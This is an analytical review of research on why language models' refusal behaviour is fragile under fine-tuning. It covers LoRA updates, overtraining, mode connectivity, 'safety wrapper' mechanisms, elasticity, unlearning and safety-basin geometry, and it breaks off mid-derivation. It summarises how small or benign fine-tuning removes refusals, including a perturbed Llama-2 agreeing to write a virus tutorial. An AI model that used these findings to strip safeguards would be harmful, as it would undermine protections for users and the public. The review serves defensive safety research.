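The format limits an update's rank but not its content. An update of 65,536 numbers can help turn a model into a French tutor or into one that never refuses, and it takes up the same storage and memory either way. Changes to refusals may even fit the format well, since Wei and colleagues had to remove only a few ranks to damage Llama-2's safety. So a provider can't protect refusals just by limiting customers to small updates.

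LoRA makes harmful and useful updates equally small, but updates of the same size can take different amounts of time to train, as the toy model with two weights showed. Whether harmful and useful updates train equally quickly depends on the model being fine-tuned.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

If customizability and fragility were one property, they would rise and fall together. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found cases in which they didn't. They took checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, from three open models: OLMo-1B (0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens), OLMo-2-7B (0.08 to 3.9 trillion) and Amber-7B (0.12 to 1.3 trillion). They fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, using the conversation dataset Anthropic-HH or the instruction collection TÜLU, and in separate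 runs to understand images. For each checkpoint, they chose the step size that gave the best score on the new task, so that later checkpoints were not held back by settings that suited earlier ones.

The OLMo-1B base model kept improving until the end of pretraining. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, however, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it had dropped to the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. In the image runs, by contrast, scores on image tasks kept rising with more pretraining, while the loss of general skills got worse.

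The 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

Published checkpoints come from a single run in which the step size gradually shrinks, so they differ in step size as well as in number of tokens. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the step size fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much worse each model became at predicting web text. The noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained on more tokens. They call this progressive sensitivity, and they found it again when they replaced the noise with fine-tuning at a fixed step size.

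Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows. Later, its sensitivity grows faster, and extra pretraining makes the model worse after fine-tuning. Tuning the step size helped only in some cases. On four of the six tasks the paper shows for models with 30 million weights, long pretraining eventually led to worse prediction of web text after fine-tuning. On two of the six, it led to worse results on the new task itself.

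A simplified model shows why this might happen. A two-layer linear network learns its pretraining task one feature at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning feature n, of strength σₙ, lowers the loss by σₙ². But noise can now damage that feature too. If the network has width d and the noise has size γ, this adds about 2dγ²σₙ to the expected loss, so the net change is

(2dγ² − σₙ) σₙ

For strong features this is negative, so learning them helps. Once σₙ drops below 2dγ², each further feature does more harm than good, because the network gains little from such weak features and learning them gives it more to lose. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task. Holding the weights near their starting point delays the decline, but the network then learns the new task less well. Real language models aren't linear, so the theory only illustrates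 the mechanism.

The phrase "harder to fine-tune" covers both a loss of old skills and a lower score on the new task. Only the lower score is evidence that fragility and adaptability are different properties, because losing old skills is fragility itself. Lower scores on the new task appeared for OLMo-1B on AlpacaEval and for the small models on two tasks. In those cases, extra pretraining made a model both easier to damage and worse at learning. The effect on OLMo-1B was only a few per cent, but even a small effect of this kind is inconsistent with strict identity.

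Springer and colleagues did not measure safety. Their benchmarks covered instruction following, image understanding, reasoning and general knowledge. They used Anthropic-HH, which Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, only as instruction data. The claim that longer pretraining also makes refusals more fragile is therefore an inference. It is plausible because refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, but a model learns most of its refusals after pretraining, so they may not be as sensitive as the skills it learned earlier.

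### Where the sensitivity comes from

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the problem more to the shrinking step size than to the number of tokens. Large steps diverge where the curvature is high, so a model trained with them can settle only where the loss surface is fairly flat. Smaller steps allow it into sharper regions. Two of the models they studied, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, kept a constant step size for most of their pretraining. Estimated sharpness stayed level during that time and climbed steeply once the step size began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

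The timing suggests that small step sizes may make a model more sensitive, but the evidence is correlational. In the small models that Springer and colleagues trained, sensitivity grew with the number of tokens even though the step size always ended at zero. This doesn't settle whether small step sizes are the cause, because the longer runs also spent more steps at small step sizes.

Rofin and colleagues instead interpret overtrained models as more plastic, meaning quicker both to learn new things and to forget old ones. If so, speed of learning and fragility rise together, as the identity claim predicts. But their study deliberately left out how well the fine-tuned models did on unseen examples of the new task, so it doesn't show that the sharper models learned the task better.

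Can a developer make a model less fragile without making it worse at learning? Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this directly. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the loss on the old data rises by about

½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ is the curvature in that direction. As long as fine-tuning stays within one basin, a flatter basin should preserve more of the old skills over the same distance. The formula is only approximate. It usually overestimated the forgetting in these experiments, and it underestimated the damage in Springer and colleagues' tests with large changes.

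Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization to find flatter regions. At each step, this method moves the weights slightly toward higher loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. They then compared forgetting in models that had reached the same loss on the new task. After fine-tuning on computer code, loss on general text had risen by 0.1 for a model with 60 million weights pretrained with this method, compared with 0.5 for one pretrained in the usual way.

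The method also worked on OLMo-2-1B when used only for a final 50 billion tokens of training. Forgetting fell by 31% after fine-tuning on the mathematics dataset MetaMath and by 35% after Tülu-3, but it did not fall after fine-tuning on a music dataset. The model averaged 42.9 before fine-tuning, compared with 43.2 for the standard version.

These models became much less fragile and learned just as well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adaptability requires fragility. But the skills being protected were again general. A model that keeps its general skills during benign fine-tuning will probably keep them during harmful fine-tuning too, which would help an attacker. Whether a similar method could protect refusals depends on the curvature of safety behaviour, which Watts and colleagues did not measure.

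### Size, pretraining and the loss of safety

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) show the most direct link between pretraining and fragile safety in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They trained models on safe answers, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones, and scored the models' safety. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost safety faster at first and more slowly later. Checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama showed the same pattern as pretraining increased from 2.0 to 2.5 and then 3.0 trillion tokens.

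The pattern wasn't specific to safety, since models trained to write positive film reviews and then trained on negative ones behaved the same way. Ji and colleagues explain it with a theory in which a model compresses all its training data, and further training disturbs its fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Safety data are tiny compared with pretraining data, so the model loses its safety training first. However, the theory assumes the model trained on all the datasets together. Real fine-tuning comes last and uses only the new data, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

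*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) covered a much wider range of models, 24 open ones from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights each. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster from small amounts of harmful data. Google's Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend. If that exception is real, size alone doesn't determine how quickly a model loses its safety, and it would be worth finding out what was different about Gemma 2.

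Larger models can learn a new task with fewer trainable parameters, and most of them lose their safety faster. This pattern would appear if easy customization and shallow safety had a common cause, or if they were one property. But the evidence on adaptation and the evidence on safety come from separate studies, which used different models and measured different things.

Evidence on the length of pretraining is harder to reconcile with the claim that shallow safety and easy customization are one property. TinyLlama checkpoints lost their safety faster as pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Over much the same range, OLMo-1B, a model of about the same size, became worse at following instructions after fine-tuning. Longer pretraining seems to make safety more fragile and customization poorer. But TinyLlama also abandoned positive film reviews faster, so extra pretraining may speed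 up early change of every kind while lowering the final score. In that case, shallow safety and easy customization might still be one property if both are measured by speed, but not if customization is measured by final score. To find out, researchers would have to fine-tune the same checkpoints on harmful and on benign data and count the steps each takes.

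## What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Premises 2 and 3 of the argument are that safety training is a small change and that another small change can reverse it. A model's answers can't show whether this is true, because a model that refuses a request may have lost the ability to fulfil it or may have kept the ability and learned not to use it. Researchers try to tell the two apart by measuring where the weights end up after fine-tuning, looking for remains of the old computation inside the network, and timing how quickly an old behaviour returns with further training. Most of this work uses small models and tasks other than refusal, so applying it to safety training assumes that the findings carry over to larger models and to refusal.

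### Straight paths between models

Suppose two trained models have the same design but different weights, θ₁ and θ₂. We can mix them:

θ(a) = (1 − a)θ₁ + aθ₂

At a = 0 this is the first model, at a = 1 the second, and in between it is a blend on the straight line from one to the other. If the loss stays low along the whole line, the models have linear mode connectivity. If it rises, there is a barrier, whose height *BUMP* (2026) defines as

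max L(θ(a)) − ½ [L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)]

where L is the loss and the maximum runs over all a from 0 to 1.

A network with two weights can show both cases. It multiplies its input by u and then by v, and it should return the input unchanged, so we can take its loss to be (uv − 1)². The settings (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1) all have zero loss. Halfway between (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) is (1.5, 0.75), where the loss is (1.125 − 1)² ≈ 0.016, so there is hardly any barrier. Halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is (0, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 1.

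The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function because the two minus signs cancel, so a barrier between two models doesn't prove that they work differently. Larger networks have many such symmetries. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. Researchers can allow for this by aligning the two models' neurons before measuring the barrier.

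Low-loss paths can also be curved. The curve uv = 1, for example, has zero loss from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). In large networks, researchers can usually find a low-loss curve between any two trained models, so finding one is weak evidence that the models are similar. Straight low-loss paths are rarer. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), they typically appear when two models share an early stretch of training or when someone has aligned their neurons. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share all of pretraining, so we should expect straight low-loss paths between them.

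### Fine-tuned models often share a basin

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) looked for these paths in image classifiers. They took a network pretrained on the photo collection ImageNet and fine-tuned it on 50,000 images of a single type (photographs, clip art, quick sketches or chest X-rays). They also trained the same architecture from random weights on the same images.

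Two fine-tuned copies generally had no performance barrier between them, and some blends of their weights did slightly better than either copy. Two copies trained from scratch had a clear barrier, even when they started from identical random weights. On clip art, the fine-tuned copies were 178 units apart in weight space and the copies trained from scratch were 822 apart. On chest X-rays, the two distances were much more similar, at 200 and 255, but the copies trained from scratch still had a barrier between them.

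Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin as a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points, with nearly constant loss inside and higher loss just outside. In the basin they found for photographs, error rates averaged 21.1% and typically differed from that average by less than half a percentage point. Fine-tuning the network on different types of image, such as clip art and photographs, also seemed to leave it in the same basin.

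If safety training works like this, the pretrained model, the safety-trained model and a customer's version of it lie in the same basin of the loss on ordinary tasks. Someone could then turn one into another without making the model incompetent along the way. This fits the 2023 experiments, in which harmful fine-tuning removed refusals and left ordinary skills intact. Whether a small change to the weights removes refusals also depends on its direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that small random changes leave refusals in place.

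The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a relatively small change that usually keeps a language model in the basin it reached in pretraining. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between language models fine-tuned with LoRA for different purposes. The barriers grew as fine-tuning went on but were still below 0.35 after five times the normal duration. The paper attributes the low barriers to LoRA's limit on the rank of the update, so longer training with full updates might give a different result.

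Fine-tuning can, however, take a model into a new basin without anyone intending it, and the basin can affect how the model reaches its answers. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned many copies of the small language model BERT on the same data, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. On each of three tasks, the copies fell into separate clusters, with straight low-loss paths within a cluster and barriers between clusters. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, models in one cluster tended to rely on shared words, which can lead a model to conclude from "The dog scared the cat" that the dog was scared by the cat. Models in the other cluster relied more on sentence structure. With further training, some models near the edge of their cluster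 moved to the other one, but those near the centre became more firmly settled.

### Mechanisms and missing paths

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) made the link between basins and ways of reaching an answer more precise. In its definition, a model is invariant to an attribute of the input, such as the background of a photograph, if changing only that attribute doesn't raise the model's loss. Two models have similar mechanisms if they are invariant to the same attributes. A model that recognizes cows by their shape and one that recognizes them by the grass behind them may score equally well on ordinary photographs, but they have different mechanisms.

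Their main claim, a conjecture, is that two models must have different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after allowing for symmetries. They showed that this holds for a simplified network with one hidden layer and supported it with experiments on larger networks. The premise that fine-tuning changes little depends on the converse, that models joined by a straight low-loss path have similar mechanisms, which has exceptions. In a purely linear model, for instance, such a path joins any two perfect solutions, even if they use different attributes.

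Lubana and colleagues added a small box to pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, and used the box's position to indicate the correct class. Networks trained on these pictures learned to rely on the box. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on pictures without boxes. With small or medium steps, the fine-tuned network stayed connected to the original by a straight path and still relied on the box whenever one was present. With large steps, a barrier appeared on that path and the network stopped relying on the box. But large steps can also damage the features learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning may then need nearly as much data as training from scratch.

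They also designed a method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, to change the mechanism deliberately. It adds two terms to the usual loss on clean pictures. The first creates a barrier by raising the loss, up to a set limit, at random points on the line back to the original network. The second pulls together the network's average internal representations of pictures with and without the box, class by class. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean pictures, for networks originally trained on pictures of which 60% had boxes.

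| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning, small steps | Ordinary fine-tuning, medium steps | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the right class | 98.7% | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, picture replaced by another | 90.1% | 83.4% | 8.8% |

In the last row, a network counts as correct if it outputs the class that the box indicates, so a network that doesn't use the box should score about 10%. The three networks are almost equally accurate on clean pictures. Only the one with the new mechanism had stopped using the box, and it lost less than two points of accuracy on those pictures.

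The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Accuracy was 42.7% without the box and 65.0% with it, so the network still used the box to some extent. The method also requires the developer to know which attribute the model should ignore and to have data with and without that attribute. This is easy for a coloured box but would be much harder for harmful behaviour, which has no single visible cue.

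Safety training may have the same weakness as the ordinary fine-tuning in this table. Testing a model on the kind of data used to correct it can make the correction look complete even when the old mechanism is still there. But this experiment did not involve training a network to refuse anything, and the box was an unusually simple cue.

### A wrapper over surviving abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of small language models to see how fine-tuning had changed an existing skill. They pretrained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

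Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model that could count a's to count b's instead. When pretraining had contained hardly any examples of counting b's, the model roughly kept its ability to count a's and added a step on top, which they call a wrapper. After fine-tuning with small weight updates, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. A simple classifier could also still read the number of a's from the model's internal activity.

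They then trained the fine-tuned models to count *a* again. If pretraining had included many examples of counting *b*, the old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. If it had included almost none, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A control model that had learned to count *b* but never *a* took about 4,500 steps, with a larger step size, to reach perfect accuracy.

These numbers support premise 2 better than premise 3. The wrapper was thin enough that deleting a few neurons removed it, but gradient descent needed thousands of steps to undo it. That was only a third fewer than the control needed to learn the skill. As in the toy example with two weights, gradient descent can be slow to reverse a small change.

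A second experiment used models trained to write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. In one version of the test, the fine-tuned model and a control that had never seen twists in pretraining both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model had reached 56% and the control 31%. After 300 steps they were at 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The fine-tuned model had therefore kept much of what it needed to write twists.

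Jain and colleagues conclude that a developer can accidentally strip off a model's "safety wrapper" by fine-tuning it on an unrelated task. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but they didn't test refusals. Their results also depend on fine-tuning with much smaller steps than pretraining, which is the usual practice. In the counting task they used steps 10 or 100 times smaller, and the larger steps sometimes erased more of the old skill. Some of the shallowness may therefore come from how people fine-tune rather than from an unavoidable property of the models.

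If fine-tuning usually adds a thin wrapper around existing abilities, it does so whether it trains the model to refuse requests or to teach French. The ease of customizing a model and the shallowness of its safety would then have a common cause. But this doesn't establish premise 4, because two thin wrappers around the same abilities could still depend on different parts of the model.

### Elasticity

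Ji and colleagues go further and argue that models tend to move back towards their pretrained behaviour, a property they call elasticity. In their compression theory, storing a token takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well.

The theory has three datasets: a very large one, D₁, for pretraining; a much smaller one, D₂, for safety training; and a still smaller one, D₃, for later fine-tuning. As D₃ grows, the theorem says, the rate at which compression of D₂ changes is proportional to

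(|D₁| / |D₂|) × the rate at which compression of D₁ changes

where |D| is the size of a dataset. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, later fine-tuning affects the fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as strongly, up to a constant. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in a row. The same force stretches the weak spring a long way and the stiff one hardly at all, and the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness.

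The theorem makes strong assumptions: one model is fitted to all three datasets at once, the datasets are independent, and their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name this choice of distribution as the theory's main limitation. The theorem also seems to have a sign problem. They define a normalized compression rate as a constant minus the ordinary rate, so a rise should mean better compression, but they interpret the rise as a loss of fit. The ratio between the two changes may still hold, but the theorem as written doesn't show that the fit gets worse.

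The first experiment compared moving models forwards and backwards through their training. The researchers fine-tuned base models in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones (forwards), and later copies on answers written by earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were considerable, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different answers as training data, so the backwards loss may be lower simply because earlier copies wrote text that was easier to predict.

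In another experiment, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers scored higher for safety at first, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. This is in tension with the theorem, which implies that a model's fit to a larger safety dataset should change less during later fine-tuning.

The scores fell quickly and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models had returned to near their pretrained behaviour. This result alone is weak evidence of a pull towards that behaviour, because training on unsafe answers would lower a safety score anyway, and the score can't fall forever. A reversed experiment, which trained models to write negative film reviews first and positive ones second, strengthens the evidence slightly because it showed the same fast early change.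 The pattern also held for the 72-billion-weight Qwen1.5 on film reviews, and for a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The experiments therefore moderately support the idea that recent training on little data is easy to undo, but they give less support to the proposed law. If the idea is right, it also applies to customers' fine-tuning, since their datasets are small too. It would make the pretraining data a natural place to intervene. Ji and colleagues mention cleaning those data as an effective but expensive option.

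### Moving the model further away

If old behaviour returns because fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, changing them more might prevent it. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested this on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular training examples. The experiments used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the unwanted images, and the retrained models served as the standard for real forgetting.

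In the main test, the researchers tried to make a network forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. Several methods lowered accuracy on these pictures to around 50%, about the level of the replacement network. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on only the remaining pictures. The replacement network stayed at about 50% on the forgotten pictures, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% for some methods, because those networks had kept the information and only stopped using it.

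The networks that recovered most easily had moved only a short distance from the original and had no barrier on the straight line back to it. The replacement had a barrier, and so did networks from methods that gave some resistance. Siddiqui and colleagues then tried to create separation. One method added random noise to every weight and retrained the network on the remaining pictures, and another rewarded the network for moving away from its original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. A version of connectivity-based fine-tuning produced a large barrier but only a short move. It gave less protection on CIFAR-10, though it did much better on CIFAR-100. Overall, distance predicted resistance more reliably than the barrier did.

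The best-defended networks were also the least accurate on ordinary test images, which Siddiqui and colleagues describe as a fundamental tension. Their results on Imagenette, a set of larger images, suggest a narrower conclusion. In the table, "relearning" means fine-tuning on only the remaining images, and SCRUB is an earlier method that changes the network's outputs on the unwanted images.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy, before and after relearning | Accuracy on forgotten pictures, before and after relearning |
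|---|---|---|
| Training a replacement from scratch | 87.3% → 86.4% | 67.5% → 63.5% |
| SCRUB | 85.8% → 86.5% | 85.7% → 93.4% |
| Adding noise | 83.2% → 84.7% | 74.0% → 78.9% |
| Rewarding distance | 83.7% → 84.3% | 84.4% → 73.9% |

The replacement resisted relearning best. It was more accurate than SCRUB before relearning and about as accurate afterward, so resistance doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell with the shortcuts, which damage a trained network and then repair it, whereas the replacement required repeating all of the training.

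Distance and barriers can't be the whole explanation either. If someone trained a second network from scratch on all the pictures, including the unwanted ones, the results of Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that it would lie far from the original, behind a barrier, but it would still have learned the unwanted pictures. Distance can even grow without any change in behaviour, since the weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function in the two-weight network. A long move probably helps when it destroys the old solution on the way, and the distance is only a sign that this may have happened. The sign can also fail in practice. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied the same settings to a network with about twice as many weights, the method that rewards distance no longer prevented relearning.

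### Whether a new basin would cost adaptability

A developer might be able to move a language model to a basin where its safety is harder to undo and still leave it easy to customize. Being in a different basin can't be a handicap in itself, because separately pretrained models normally lie in different basins and people fine-tune them without trouble. The danger is that the move destroys what the model learned in pretraining. When Neyshabur and colleagues trained two networks on the same 50,000 clip-art images, the pretrained one reached 74.3% accuracy and the one that started from random weights reached 57.9%.

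Several ways of changing a model's weights carry this risk. Large training steps can distort pretrained features, and adding noise erases some of them. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes blending trained weights with random ones to slow relearning. This blending partly returns the model to an untrained state, and may also slow learning that the developer wants. Connectivity-based fine-tuning is more encouraging because it changed one mechanism while keeping nearly all the accuracy on clean pictures.

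None of these experiments measured whether the networks became harder to customize. Lubana and colleagues tested their networks only on the task they had just trained them for. Siddiqui and colleagues came closest, because they recorded ordinary accuracy after further fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the network with added noise recovered from 86.0% to 89.6%, while one treated with a gentler and less resistant method recovered from 88.2% to 92.8%. The gap didn't close, but the further training used pictures the networks had already seen. No experiment tested whether the moved model could learn something new, such as French, and none tested a language model's refusals.

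Refusals may also be harder to protect in this way than forgotten pictures. A barrier blocks the direct path back to the original model, but an attacker needs only a model that complies. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety, fine-tuning still removed the refusals, apparently by building new pathways around the frozen weights. Fine-tuning might do the same to a model in a new basin if that model still has the knowledge to answer harmful requests.

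## How harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety

Fine-tuning usually leaves a model in the basin of its ordinary skills, but it can still weaken refusals, as the 2023 experiments with harmless datasets such as Alpaca showed. Screening the data doesn't solve the problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that toxicity filters can catch harmful training examples but let benign ones through. If learning anything useful always disturbs refusals, premise 4 is largely right and weaker safety is an unavoidable effect of customization. But if the damage varies with the data, the training settings or the model, developers may be able to avoid it.

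### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of chat models in random directions to see when they stopped refusing. The moved model is

θ(α) = θ + αd

Here d is a random direction, scaled in each layer to the length of that layer's weights, so α = 0.1 moves each layer's weights by a tenth of their length. The team tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. At each point along the line, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a failure.

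Near the original weights, the failure rate hardly changed, but further out it jumped almost all at once. Peng and colleagues call the region before the jump a safety basin. Scores on three sets of exam questions declined gradually instead. A quarter of the way out in one direction, Llama-2 still wrote fluently but agreed to write a tutorial on computer viruses. At α = 0.5, it produced gibberish.

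They summarized each model's basin in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − failure rate in per cent), over α from −0.5 to 0.5

VISAGE scores were averaged over three random directions. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3, while Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 77.4 in one table and 73.3 in another. As released, both models failed on only a few of the 520 requests in a longer test, so VISAGE detects a difference that an ordinary safety test would miss.

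There is little evidence that this difference predicts what fine-tuning does. Peng and colleagues checked the prediction on only these two models, and only with harmful data. After ten harmful examples, Llama-2 failed on 85.2% of requests and Vicuna on 89.2%. After a hundred, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. Vicuna failed more often both times, as predicted, but with two models the prediction would be right half the time by chance, and both models failed on most requests anyway. The score also mixes loss of safety with general breakdown, because gibberish contains no refusal phrase. It depends on the system prompt as well as the weights: an older Mistral model's score fell from 74.1 to 20.8 when the team removed its default system prompt.

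*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so the shape isn't special to safety. The paper traces the disagreement to scoring: the exam scores in the earlier work used the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, which change smoothly, while counting right and wrong answers produces a flat floor with a steep edge.

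Part of the basin shape must therefore come from measuring safety by counting refusals. A model keeps refusing as long as refusal is its most likely response, and the probability of refusal can fall a long way before that changes. Chen and colleagues think counting doesn't fully explain the shape, because noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B worded their refusals of a hacking request differently but all still refused. Either way, a developer who only counts refusals may see no warning until the model is close to the edge of the basin.

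### What the size of a basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues measured basin size by adding independent random noise to every weight. With a standard deviation of 0.003, Qwen2.5-7B still behaved safely on at least 90% of harmful requests. Spread over about 7 billion weights, such noise moves the model a total distance of

0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251

They compared this with the distances that fine-tuning covers.

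| Move from Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise at the measured basin size | 251 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, step size 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, step size 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.071 |
| Limit of the theoretical guarantee | 0.01 |

Even the longer Alpaca run moved the model only about 1% of the basin's radius. But when the researchers extended the line from the original model through the Alpaca model, safety failed sooner than it did in a random direction. Safety collapsed quickly along the line set by harmful fine-tuning, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

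A model can withstand a random move of 251 and still be vulnerable to a much shorter, targeted one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose safety depends on 1,000 directions out of 7 billion. Random noise spreads evenly over all 7 billion, so it moves the model only 0.003 × √1,000 ≈ 0.09 within those 1,000. A harmful run that moves directly along the sensitive directions can go almost as far within them with a total movement of 0.071. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any small set of sensitive directions. A basin's width under random noise is therefore a poor guide to how far fine-tuning can safely go.

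Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that covers every direction, including the worst:

safety score after the move ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − distance / σ)

Here σ is the size of the noise, p is the original model's average score under that noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the bound guarantees a score of 61% after a move of 0.003, but only 2% after a move of 0.01. The Alpaca runs went 25 and 314 times as far as that. The bound also applies to a model whose owner adds fresh noise to the weights before using it, but anyone who has the weights can leave the noise out.

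Larger models have wider basins. The 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 had one nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version, and the smallest version hardly had one. Peng and colleagues saw the same trend in Llama-2. Chen and colleagues infer that larger models should withstand fine-tuning better, but Bowen and colleagues found that larger models mostly learned harmful behaviour faster. Larger models could have wider basins and still learn harmful behaviour faster if width under random noise and speed of harmful learning are separate properties, as the calculation above suggests.

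Developers can also widen a basin on purpose. Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights of a small model (127 million parameters) throughout pretraining. When they later fine-tuned it on Alpaca, its loss on general text rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a model pretrained in the usual way. Both models learned the new data about equally fast. These results agree with Watts and colleagues' findings for sharpness-aware pretraining, though neither experiment measured refusals.

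### How an update at right angles can still do damage

Benign fine-tuning can damage safety, which is surprising if safety depends on few directions, because an unrelated task should miss them almost entirely, just as random noise does. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, by a team at Princeton University, offers an explanation.

The argument starts from a set of safety-related requests and their ideal answers. The safety loss Δu is the fall in the average log-probability of those answers after fine-tuning. The team assumes that the released model already answers ideally. Then Δu equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the released model's answers and the fine-tuned model's answers. This divergence is zero at the released weights and never negative, so the released model sits at the bottom of a bowl. The slope there is zero, and for a small change Δθ in the weights the curvature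 decides the loss:

Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The matrix F is the Fisher information matrix:

F = average of v vᵀ, where v is the gradient of log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x. The average is over safety requests and answers drawn from the model. A direction has high curvature under F if a small step along it changes the probabilities of the answers a lot.

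We can split any change in the weights into components a₁, a₂, … along the natural axes of F, which have curvatures λ₁, λ₂, …. The safety loss is then ½(λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …). With curvatures of 100 and 0.01, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along the sharp axis and by 0.00005 along the flat one.

The paper then sets three requirements, which together make up its alignment instability condition:

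1. Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions carry nearly all the curvature of F.
2. Initial orthogonality: the first fine-tuning update is almost at right angles to those sensitive directions.
3. Curvature coupling: the fine-tuning loss bends the model's path towards them.

To follow the path, treat gradient descent as continuous motion, with time t equal to the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The velocity is −g, where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. As the model moves, the gradient changes too, at a rate set by the matrix H of the loss's second derivatives. This gives the motion an acceleration of Hg, so early in training

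θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

By initial orthogonality, the term −tg contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. The acceleration term can. Let P be the operation that keeps only the sensitive part of a vector. Curvature coupling requires the length of F^½PHg, which weights each sensitive direction by the square root of its curvature, to be at least some positive number γ. The weighted drift is then at least about ½γt². Since the safety loss is half the square of the weighted drift,

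Δu ≥ about ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴ / 8

Doubling the early training time multiplies this bound by 2⁴ = 16.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Let m be a weight that the new task needs and s a weight that refusals depend on. Both start at 0, where the model is safe, and the fine-tuning loss is

½(m − 1)² + ½s² + 0.2ms

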